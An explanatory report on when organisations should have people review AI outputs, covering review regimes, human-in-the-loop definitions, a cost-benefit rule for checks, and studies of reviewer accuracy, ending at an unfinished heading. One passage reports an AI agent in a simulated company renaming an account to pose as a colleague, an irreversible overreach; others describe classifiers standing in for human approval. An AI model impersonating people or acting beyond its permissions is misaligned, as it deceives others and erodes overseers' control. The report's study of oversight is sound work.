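# When organisations should have people review AI outputs: safety, legitimacy and competitive speed

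## What is human review of AI outputs, and what can an organisation choose?

Human review of AI outputs means that a person assesses something an artificial intelligence (AI) system has produced and has the power to accept, change or reject it. Organisations use it to stop errors before they do harm and to keep someone answerable for decisions. But review takes time, and AI systems can produce far more than an organisation's staff can read. Every organisation that uses AI therefore has a review regime, a set of written or habitual rules on who reviews which outputs, when and how closely.

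The European Union's AI Act lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as AI outputs, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on the vocabulary of human involvement, also counts outputs that trigger actions. Content may include legal briefs. Law Gazette (2026) reported a count of 1,598 court cases, as of 9 June 2026, in which generative AI had made up content, mostly case law. A decision may be to refuse a loan or an insurance claim. An output may also be an edit to a program's code, which a colleague traditionally reads before it goes into the product. AI agents take a goal, plan how to reach it and carry out the plan with software tools, so their output may be an action such as deleting a file or transferring money. In the McKinsey survey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations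 with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

A legal brief has no effect until someone files it, so a person can easily review it first. An AI agent's actions take effect immediately, so a person can review them beforehand only if someone has built in a pause.

### One claim, five regimes

Suppose an insurer uses AI to draft decisions to pay a claim, pay part of it or refuse it. The strictest regime is prior review of everything, where a person must finish checking each draft before it takes effect. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes such a system, which the German insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims on food spoiled in power cuts. Seven AI agents share the work, which includes checking that the policy covers the loss, that a storm hit the area and that nothing suggests fraud, and calculating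 the payout. An audit agent then writes a summary, and a human claims handler decides whether to pay. The process takes less than five minutes from filing to that final review.

The insurer could instead require prior review only of flagged cases. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* explains that, for pet insurance in Germany, software compares the vet's invoice with the policy and cases go to human experts when the system is uncertain. In 2025, 49.7% of claims were processed with no person involved. Flags can also depend on the sum at stake or on which way the decision goes. In the Australian scheme, Allianz sends potential rejections to experienced handlers. With any of these triggers, if the system is confident but wrong and nothing else flags the case, no one reviews the mistake beforehand.

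Later review happens after the output has taken effect and can cover all outputs or a sample. Staff at Allianz regularly check samples of the automated pet claims, according to Allianz's *The Top 10 Questions and Answers*. The insurer can use these samples to estimate how often its system makes mistakes, but staff can correct only the mistakes in the claims they check.

Under automated review, tests, rules or another AI system check outputs without a person. If the food-spoilage process had no handler at the end, its audit agent would be doing this alone. Software developers already use automated review on a large scale. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic began to make it the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, for most individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the agent used to ask its user for permission before acting,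 whereas now a classifier, a second AI component, allows or blocks its actions.

The last regime has no check, so payments and refusals go out as drafted. The insurer hears about its mistakes from customers, who have good reason to complain about a wrong refusal but little reason to report an overpayment. An escaped error is a wrong output that takes effect because no check stopped it. Every regime lets some errors escape. In practice, insurers mix regimes, as Allianz does.

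### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe these arrangements with the metaphor of a loop. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several fields. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm, and in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the human supplied responses that developers used to train the system further. The phrase still carries all of these meanings, which is one reason two managers can agree to have a human in the loop but have different systems in mind.

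Baum and Laux define these terms more cleanly, by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces an output by default but they can step in to prevent or change it. Suppose the claims handler goes home early. She was in the loop if the claim has to wait until morning, and on the loop at most if the payment goes out anyway. People commonly call a process "out of the loop" when it runs with nobody in a position to intervene.

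By this test, systems that their owners call "in the loop" are often "on the loop", partly because owners use the term loosely. Allianz applies "Human in the Loop" to all its AI, including the pet claims that pay out automatically. Its definition, designated people who monitor the AI and can intervene or correct outcomes, describes humans on the loop. People also remove approval gates as they use a system. When a coding agent asks for permission and its user clicks "don't ask again", later commands of that kind run by default. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either done this for shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer) or used a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

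Organisations also have a legal reason to prefer the stronger label. Two Black homeowners sued the American insurer State Farm, alleging that it scrutinised Black policyholders' claims more closely. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) reports that the company admitted using almost two dozen automated or rules-based tools to route claims and help identify possible fraud, but argued that employees had decided each claim at their own discretion. If that argument succeeds, the plaintiffs may have to sue individually instead of as a class. The health insurer UnitedHealth likewise maintained that its AI was only a guide, while plaintiffs say the tool overrode physicians' decisions. In such disputes, how often employees departed from what the software proposed would be better evidence than an organisation chart.

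A required approval step can still be worthless. By Baum and Laux's definition, someone who must click "approve" on every claim is in the loop even if they judge none of them, but Baum and Laux don't consider this oversight. Review is nominal when it exists on paper but rarely changes an outcome because the reviewer lacks time, skill, information, authority or motive. Legal definitions of human involvement differ in how far they exclude nominal review.

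An alert person who monitors an AI system and can stop it may protect customers better than an inattentive reviewer who must approve each output. Moving from approval to monitoring therefore does not necessarily weaken protection. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described having people in the loop, where they approve outputs, as today's default. Many expected people to move on the loop, where they monitor the system and step in when needed, as confidence grows.

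### The separate choices inside a regime

Coverage is the share of outputs that a person reviews, and it varies widely between organisations. In McKinsey's *The state of AI*, a 2025 survey, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees review all the content it creates before use. IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows* adds that a similar share said people check 20% or less, and that law firms and other professional services were much more likely than others to review everything. Coverage also depends on what one counts. If an insurer has 900 claims of $200 and 100 claims of $5,000, and its staff review only the large ones, they cover 10% of the claims and about 74% of the money.

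Review can happen before an output takes effect (prior review) or afterwards. If the insurer holds a day's decisions and releases them together once a handler has been through the batch, that is still prior review. With agents, people can step in at more points. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it runs and auditing it afterwards. People seem to engage differently at different points. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval but only 3% of its individual permission requests, though some of that gap may reflect that plans contain more to disagree with. Periodic review after the fact scales more easily than approving plans or permission requests, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026)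 predicts that it will become more common for this reason.

Depth is how much of the work behind an output the reviewer examines. Passi and Singh describe an agent that was asked to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent them all, and because that fly happened to be typical, the final figures fell within the permitted tolerance. A reviewer who checked only the result would have passed it. Similarly, if an insurer checks only the payout, it will miss cases where its AI reached the right amount from the wrong clause of the policy, and the next claim under that clause may come out wrong. But deeper review takes more time, because there can be a lot to read. Passi and Singh cite a case in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words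 in all, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

The reviewer's authority determines what she can do about a problem she finds. Victoria University of Wellington's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026) takes it as common ground that the human in the loop must be able to overturn the AI's output. Formal power is not enough if the handler has two minutes per claim and must justify every departure from the draft to her manager. Passi and Singh warn that people in such posts become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for failures they could not prevent. Such pressure can also increase automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation when it is wrong or to miss problems it did not flag.

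The reviewer may be the person who asked the AI for the work, a colleague, a specialist or somebody outside the organisation. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, separates first-degree overseers, who help to make the original decision, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards. At Meta, the owner of Facebook, human moderators can be first-degree overseers, while the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the removal of posts, is second-degree. The two roles require different skills. A doctor who uses a diagnostic AI has to know medicine, whereas an auditor of the same system may need statistics more than medicine, to find bias across thousands of recommendations. Combining the roles also has a drawback, as Baum and Laux point out, because a handler who helps to run a process may lose the critical distance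 she needs to oversee it.

### What review is for

When an organisation makes these choices, it wants to reduce harmful errors, make legitimate decisions and act quickly, but these aims conflict. A decision is legitimate if the people it affects have reason to accept it even when it goes against them.

Faster processing benefits customers as well as shareholders. Allianz cut the processing time of its small food-spoilage claims from around seven days to less than one. Storms bring in thousands of these claims while staff are busy with damaged houses. This strains review capacity, the number of outputs that the available reviewers can properly assess in a given time. Having people thoroughly check every claim would delay payments to customers who are clearly owed them.

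Human review can also make a decision more legitimate without making it more accurate. If the insurer refuses a claim, the claimant may reasonably want a person to have considered her case and to answer for the result, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than that person would. Mistakes are also not always easy to identify. For *InsClaimBench* (2026), a set of test cases in insurance, four claims experts worked in two pairs without seeing the reference answers. They matched the reference decision on whether to pay about 97% of the time, but the members of each pair agreed on only about 91% of the smaller judgements leading to that decision. Experts who disagree that often will sometimes change a draft that was already right.

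An insurer can send every possible refusal to a handler and make simple payments automatically. Human review makes the decisions that could hurt customers more legitimate, while automation speeds up simple payments, though the insurer has to accept some overpayments. Deciding whether a particular check is worthwhile requires both calculation and value judgements.

Leaving review out can be a reasoned choice. Before Anthropic changed Claude Code's default, it ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Planted cases like this, called sentinel items, make it possible to measure the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs put before a reviewer that the reviewer detects. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers were not working on their own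 code and had less to lose than a developer who is, so their catch rate may be lower than it would be in ordinary use, but the gap is very wide. Claude Code still returns to human approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Organisations can also drift into less review without choosing it. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to admit practically any command. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Each rule saved somebody an interruption, but few of these users or their employers probably ever decided that nobody should check what the agent did.

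### Institutions that review most outputs

An organisation could also aim to be a "majority-human-review institution", a working term for one in which people review more than half of the AI outputs that take effect. The term has no settled definition, and Allianz's German pet insurance business shows why. If 49.7% of claims were fully automated, a person had some part in the other 50.3%, a slight majority. But Allianz's figure does not separate claims where a handler reviewed an AI draft from claims where she did the work herself, and only the first kind involves human review of an AI output.

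What counts as one output matters just as much. In the Australian scheme, a handler who decides every payment has reviewed all the outputs if each payment is one output. If each agent's finding on coverage, weather and fraud counts separately, and she reads only the summary, she has reviewed a minority. Anyone applying the threshold would also have to decide whether later review counts, whether to weight claims by value, and how to treat nominal review. Without a rule on nominal review, one insurer could pass the threshold by approving outputs that nobody had read, while another fell short even though its staff scrutinised every refusal and every large payment.

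## When is a human check worth its cost?

A human check is worth its cost if the losses it prevents exceed the losses it causes plus the cost of doing it. An organisation can estimate all three, at least roughly, for each kind of output.

Take an insurer that is deciding whether a claims handler should check AI drafts before they take effect. Let p be the error rate, the share of drafts that are wrong, and L the loss from each escaped error. Without review, the insurer loses p·L per draft on average. A handler with catch rate d prevents that fraction of the loss, so her detections are worth p·d·L per draft. But she will sometimes change a draft that was right. If f is the chance that she spoils a correct draft and M is the loss when she does, her mistakes cost (1 − p)·f·M per draft, because a share 1 − p of the drafts were correct to begin with. Finally, let k be the cost of the review itself,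 including her time and the cost of making the customer wait. Review pays if

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·M > k

Suppose the handler catches 60% of wrong drafts (d) and spoils 0.5% of right ones (f). A wrong draft that goes out costs $5,000 (L), as does a spoiled one (M), and each review costs $20 (k). If 2% of drafts are wrong, she prevents an average of $60 in losses per draft and causes $24.50. The net benefit of $35.50 exceeds the cost of review, so review is worthwhile. If 1% are wrong, she prevents $30 and causes $24.75. The net benefit of $5.25 is less than the cost of review, so the insurer would do better to send the drafts without it. The break-even error rate is (k + f·M) / (d·L + f·M), which here is about 1.5%.

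The insurer can also use the calculation to find how much an escaped error must cost for review to be worthwhile. At an error rate of 1%, with the other figures unchanged, review starts to save money once that cost reaches about $7,460. A manager may find it easier to compare the cost of a wrong decision with this threshold than to estimate it exactly. If correcting a caught error costs something, she should subtract that amount from L in the first term.

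People often leave the harm that reviewers do out of the calculation, which would then favour a reviewer who rejects everything. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes this point with a statistical model of detection, in which a reviewer could detect every error by rejecting everything unless false alarms were limited or penalised. In the insurer's case, at an error rate of 2%, such a reviewer would save $100 per draft by catching errors but destroy $4,900 per draft by rejecting correct work.

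The catch rate matters just as much, and measured rates vary widely. If the handler caught only 13.6% of wrong drafts, like the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, her review would prevent $13.60 of losses per draft at an error rate of 2% but cause $24.50 of losses. The insurer would be better off without her review even if it were free. If automated review first removes half of the errors, p falls from 2% to 1% for the drafts that reach her, and a human review that would have been worth its cost at 2% no longer is.

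### Deming's all-or-none rule

Factory managers faced the same choice long before AI. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician known for his work on manufacturing quality, described an all-or-none rule for inspecting parts from a supplier. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) summarises it. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one part and k₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. The cheapest policy is to inspect no parts if the share of bad ones is below k₁/k₂, and to inspect them all if it is above.

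In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent 30 cents testing each integrated circuit. A bad circuit cost $30 to repair later, so testing would have paid if more than 1% of circuits were bad. Only 0.015% were, so the firm was wasting nearly 30 cents on every circuit, or almost $18 on a set with 60 of them. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, while a mistake cost $500 to correct later. The break-even error rate was 0.05% and the actual rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

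Deming's rule is the inequality above, assuming an inspector who catches every bad part and never rejects a good one. It leads to inspecting either every part or none because the parts are interchangeable. If one part is worth checking, so is the next, and inspecting only half of them gives half the benefit. This still holds when inspectors make mistakes, as long as their mistakes on different parts are independent.

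The rule covers only one kind of part. It also assumes that the manufacturer tests every finished product before it leaves, that a product fails the test if the part is bad and passes if it is good, and that spare parts are available to replace the bad ones. AI outputs often have no such final test. If the insurer's draft is the last step, a wrong refusal goes straight to the customer, and L includes more than the cost of repair.

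The supplier's process must also be stable. Even when Deming's rule calls for no inspection, a firm should still inspect enough parts to know that the process remains in control, according to SPC for Excel. This matters even more for AI, because a new version of the model or an unfamiliar type of claim can suddenly change the error rate.

### Where the simple rule breaks down

L is an average, so it can hide a rare disaster. Suppose most escaped errors cost $500 but one in a thousand costs $4.5 million. The average is still about $5,000. An insurer that issues 10,000 drafts a year, 2% of them wrong, makes 200 errors, and in four years out of five none of them will be a $4.5 million error. Judging by its records from such a year, the insurer would put L at $500 and see no point in review. Even an insurer that knows the true average may not want to rely on it if a $4.5 million loss would ruin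 the business. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for deciding how much human review an AI agent needs, which lets the organisation add a separate limit on severe losses. The limit can cap the probability of a particular disaster, for example, or the average loss across the worst few per cent of cases.

The simple rule also treats errors as independent, but an AI system can make the same mistake many times. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the insurer's AI has misread a clause, which would make each of the next 1,000 claims under that clause wrong by $100. If a handler has a 60% chance of noticing the error in any claim she checks, a $20 check prevents an expected loss of only $3 on that claim. But if her chances are independent across claims, checking the first five gives her a 99% chance of catching the misreading if it exists. Those five checks cost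 $100 and avoid an expected loss of nearly $5,000. A small sample is the best policy here because finding one error reveals the others. If the handler misunderstands the clause in the same way as the AI, though, five checks may be no better than one.

The timing of a review matters when effects are hard to reverse. If the insurer can recover a mistaken payment in full, reviewing it afterwards may work nearly as well as reviewing it beforehand, and avoids the delay. If the insurer can recover only a fifth of the loss, the handler's error-catching is worth $12 per draft after payment, compared with $60 before.

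An AI agent's actions can be harder to reverse because they affect systems outside the agent's own memory. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account's name back.

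Wang and colleagues used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents, and concluded that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough to fix only 35. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again after a restore. Faults typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run and took most of the run to show. A person who reviews only the finished work may therefore see the problem long after the agent has acted on it.

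Some losses keep growing until somebody stops them. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its trading software, which did not involve AI. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician updating the software had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, which still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When 212 customer orders reached that server, the old function kept sending orders to the market without tracking how many shares it had already traded. It made four million trades in about 45 minutes.

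Knight had several chances to prevent this or limit the damage. It did not require a second technician to review the update. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw large positions building up, but their monitoring tool did not show the limits on those positions and could not stop the orders automatically. While trying to fix the fault, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which then began to run the old function too.

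The software update was the output that deserved human review, since nobody could have approved millions of orders by hand. If a second technician's time had cost $100, checking the update would have been worthwhile even with a one-in-four-million chance of averting the loss. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have averted it. In a case like this, L is the rate of loss multiplied by the time until someone stops it. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so an automatic cut-off would have been worth more than a vigilant person at a screen. The firm agreed to pay a further $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

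Finally, the organisation may not know p. It can estimate the error rate from past cases if it has them, but for a new use it may have to guess, and guessing too low can cost much more than guessing too high. With the insurer's figures, if no drafts are wrong, reviewing them wastes $45 per draft, $20 for the review and $25 for the correct drafts that the handler spoils. If 10% are wrong, skipping review forgoes $257.50 per draft. An organisation that has little idea of p should therefore usually start by reviewing.

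Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, finds a similar asymmetry in a model where the reviewer also decides how long to look. The chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error if there is one. Suppose κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error eventually wastes 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. The best checking time is about 4 minutes per draft if 2% are wrong, and about 12 minutes if 10% are. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error, so above that threshold a more accurate AI saves the reviewer time but does not reduce escaped errors. At an error rate of 10%, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per draft relative to the best checking time, including time later lost to errors, compared with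 about 7 minutes for one who thinks it is ten times less reliable.

Lijo also tested the effect of giving reviewers a false error rate, using AI models rather than people as the reviewers. They checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. Their instructions said that looking up a figure would take 3 minutes and an error that got through would waste 10 hours, so checking every figure would save time overall if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. In fact, 30% were. When the reviewers were given this rate, they let no errors through. When their instructions gave the rate as 3%, they mostly looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. This saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but wasted an average of 135 minutes later. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped.

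The AI reviewers were responding to costs stated in their prompts, and people might behave less mechanically. But many organisations now use AI to check AI, and there one bad estimate of p could stop the check that would have revealed the mistake.

### Sending people only the uncertain cases

So far p has been the same for every output, but an organisation can often tell that some outputs are more likely to be wrong than others. Suppose the insurer has 1,000 drafts, of which 1% are wrong, and software can pick out 100 doubtful ones, of which 8% are wrong. About 0.2% of the other 900 are then wrong. On the earlier figures, reviewing all 1,000 would leave the insurer $14,750 worse off than reviewing none, while reviewing only the doubtful 100 would leave it $19,700 better off.

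Because review capacity is scarce, organisations may have to choose which outputs to review even if every review would be worth its cost. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) points out that when the workload exceeds capacity, some outputs go unreviewed or each gets less attention, and the catch rate falls. It cites evidence that when a promotion reduces patent examiners' time per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average. If the workload keeps compounding, hiring more reviewers only postpones the overrun. At 30% growth a year, doubling review capacity postpones it by 2.6 years. Scarcity also raises k, because the cost of a review then includes the value of the other reviews the reviewer could have done.

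One way to find the doubtful cases is to ask the AI how confident it is. Chatrath and colleagues tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and a confidence level, and the researchers treated answers below a confidence threshold as sent to human review. They chose the thresholds on half of the cases and used the other half to test whether people and AI together could meet a reliability target of 76%, with a statistical margin for chance.

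Without human review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet 5 had reported higher confidence in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. An organisation that chose between them on accuracy alone could need a third more human review.

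But no clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would produce the right answer 90% of the time, but cases that are hard for an AI may also be harder for people. If so, both systems would need more review than estimated. The target was also low for medical work. At a target of 85%, every system would have had to send more than 90% of cases to people, which removes most of the benefit of routing.

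Stated confidence is more useful for some tasks than for others. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran AI tools on six kinds of document work from financial services and asked how much of the output people would need to review to leave no more than 1% of it wrong. When the tools gave no confidence level, people would have had to review 100%, because they had no basis for skipping anything. When the tools had to cite sources and state their confidence, the share fell to 49%, although in 3 of 20 configurations more errors got through than the target allowed. For summaries of long documents, confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing right from wrong. Ahuja also found that confidence thresholds chosen with hindsight make the review burden look much lighter than it would be in practice, so an organisation should test its threshold on cases that it did not use to set it.

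AI can also help people decide where to look for errors in other people's work. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated extra checks on caseworkers' decisions about how much each household receives from SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or more. A state could use a statistical risk score to select cases for an experienced reviewer to search for errors. Or it could have an AI read every file and flag specific discrepancies for the reviewer to check. In the simulation, using risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags, among the places where both methods got the error rate below 6%.

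Combining AI flags with human review brought 26 of 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, whereas AI flags alone did so for only 19. An AI that reads the file can detect a wage that a caseworker copied incorrectly from a payslip, but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned. States therefore still need people to investigate some of the cases the AI did not flag.

In the cost rule, a good flag raises p among the items people check, and may also raise d and lower k because the reviewer knows where to look. Chohlas-Wood assumed all three advantages in the simulation. A reviewer takes 5 minutes to check a flag and has an 80% chance of correcting a real error, compared with 10 minutes to search one part of a case unaided and a 50% chance of correcting the errors in it. Four in five flags are real, so a reviewer who spends an hour on flags would correct nearly eight errors. The combined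 method remained cheaper in most places when Chohlas-Wood varied these figures one at a time, but only a trial on real case files could show whether AI flags are this good.

### Which outputs to review

The table applies the cost rule to four invented cases. In each, the reviewer catches 60% of errors and spoils 0.5% of correct outputs.

| Output | Error rate (p) | Loss from an escaped error (L) | Loss from a spoiled output (M) | Cost of review (k) | Net benefit before k | Review? |
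|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of an internal meeting | 10% | $10 | $10 | $3 | $0.56 | No |
| Payment of a $200 claim | 3% | $200 | $200 | $5 | $2.63 | No |
| Refusal of a $5,000 claim | 5% | $5,000 | $5,000 | $20 | $126.25 | Yes |
| Agent's deletion of a customer database | 0.1% | $1,000,000 | $50 | $20 | $599.75 | Yes |

The case for review is strongest for the database deletion, even though it has the lowest error rate, and weakest for the meeting summary, which has the highest. Blocking a legitimate deletion causes only a short delay, so an overcautious reviewer does little harm. The case for reviewing the refusal depends on whose losses the insurer counts, because an error may cost the insurer nothing if the wrongly refused customer gives up.

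In general, the rule favours review when errors would be serious and hard to reverse, as with court filings, large payments and changes to live systems, or when a use is new and its error rate is unknown. It favours skipping review for small, frequent outputs that the organisation can easily correct, especially if a later test will catch the mistakes or if waiting would hurt people. Even then, checking a small sample can reveal repeated errors. Some outputs need only an automated check. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends sending each kind of error to the simplest mechanism that can detect it.

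High stakes do not justify review if the reviewer cannot tell a right output from a wrong one. The organisation then has to give the reviewer better evidence, find another safeguard or keep the AI away from the task. It may also be better off without the AI if checking an output takes nearly as long as doing the task by hand. Ahuja argues that a tool can be worth using even with full review if checking is quick, as when the tool copies fields from a document, but not if the reviewer has to make the whole judgement again. Many professional tasks fall between these extremes. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of such tasks, experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. Lijo calculates that people who review every draft at that pace could work at most 3.7 times faster than without AI, even if the AI wrote its drafts instantly.

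## Do human reviewers catch AI errors and improve the result?

Human reviewers usually catch some AI errors, but they also change correct outputs, so review can make the result worse. To decide whether to keep a reviewer, an organisation needs to compare the reviewed output with what the AI would have produced alone. Many experiments instead compare people who have AI help with people who don't.

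### Better models, same grades

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, made both comparisons in a randomised trial with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Most came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. They did tasks from their own profession, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 AI models or no model, and experienced professionals graded the work out of 7. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 if it scored 5 or more.

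Having AI raised the average grade on self-contained analytical tasks from 3.52 to 4.34. Merali also collected answers that the models produced alone, graded on the same scale. These improved by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, and the best models averaged more than 6. But people who worked with AI averaged about 4.35 whether they had an early, small model or one of the best. They improved on the work of the weaker models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but scored well below the strongest, which scored 5 to 6 alone.

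Merali suggests two reasons. People may stop working once the result seems good enough, however good the tool is. Or they may be able to improve only work that is close to their own standard, and lower the quality of much better work towards that standard. The bonus makes the first reason doubtful, because a typical answer from the best models would have earned it unchanged. Participants who only wanted to do enough could have submitted that answer and finished early. Perhaps participants didn't recognise that the model's answer was better than their own.

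The trial tested review only indirectly. Participants used a chatbot to do a task, and they could ignore it or ask it the wrong question. Merali collected the AI-only answers separately, so participants may never have had an excellent draft to edit. If people make good drafts worse, an organisation should stop them from editing, but if they never obtain good drafts, it should generate the drafts and ask people to check them. The tasks were also short, the models had little access to tools, and the grades measured general quality, not how many errors people caught. Newer models did reduce the time per task, by about 8% for each year of progress.

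### A case in which review worked

When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, a win without a trial. Staff at the main court in Los Angeles review up to 30,000 such requests a year, spending about four minutes on each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases that creditors had won this way, which found that the court should have refused 4% outright and reduced the amount in 10%.

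The researchers then built an assistant that reads the filings and recommends whether they meet each legal requirement, quoting the passages it relies on and linking them to the original page. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, some with the assistant and some without. Those who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. The largest gains came where students otherwise had to search through many pages. For example, accuracy rose from 78% to 88% on whether the evidence supported the date of the last payment and the creditor had sued in time.

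Students with the assistant also did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. The differences were only one to three points, and Worledge and colleagues did not find them statistically significant, but they are in the opposite direction from Merali's results with the strongest models. The students and the assistant may have made different mistakes, so each could correct the other's. The students caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but they accepted some in cases that students working without the assistant got right.

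The task suited review because a student can check a quoted date in seconds but may need minutes to find it. It also had definite answers, whereas competent consultants can disagree about what makes a good report.

The evidence on serious defects is thinner because there were few of them. Students without the assistant rejected the creditor's request in 8 of the 11 case reviews where the creditor should have lost, and those with it did so in 9. The court had done much worse, refusing none of a sample of 92 requests on these grounds, although six should have failed. The students had up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist, which may help a court catch defects more than AI does. Experienced court staff might also use the assistant differently.

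### What can a weaker reviewer add?

In October 2026 Microsoft published *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which reports results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. General physicians scored 36% with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without, according to Park (2026), in the Korean news report *Better Than a Doctor*. On cases from emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. Park also reports the objection that cases as hard as the journal's normally go to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft did not test. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the cases were simulated and that the evaluation did not measure what happened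 to patients.

This study compared physicians with the AI system and did not have them check its diagnoses, but it helps to show what a reviewer would have to do. The system gets 17 out of 100 hard cases wrong. If one of these physicians is as likely to be right about those 17 as about any other hard case, she can correct about six. She would also disagree with the system on many of the 83 cases it gets right, because her own diagnosis would usually be wrong. If she overrules it on more than six of those, her review leaves more patients with a wrong diagnosis than the system would alone.

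If a missed error and a spoiled output do equal harm, the earlier rule implies that review improves the result only when d/f is greater than (1 − p)/p. Here d is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer corrects, f is the share of correct outputs she spoils, and p is the AI's error rate. If the AI gets 17% of diagnoses wrong, she must be about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a right one. If it gets 1% wrong, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

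A reviewer who is worse than the AI at the whole task can still meet this condition. Confirming a diagnosis can be much easier than thinking of it. A physician who would never have considered a rare disease may be able to confirm or exclude it with one blood test once the system has suggested it. She may also know something about the patient that is not in the record. But the cases the AI gets wrong may be harder than average for her too.

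Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, report enough data to calculate both rates for one group of doctors. In their experiment, 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They then saw the answer and sources given by an AI system called CORA, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician became less accurate.

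The published counts imply, however, that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians corrected 34% of its errors but gave a wrong final answer in 10% of the cases it got right. They were therefore about three times as likely to correct an error as to reject a correct answer, but because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong, they needed to be seven times as likely just to match its accuracy. The physicians were more accurate with CORA than without it, but less accurate than CORA alone. They had already given their own answer before they saw CORA's, so they may have been more reluctant to accept it than an ordinary reviewer would be.

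### Automation bias

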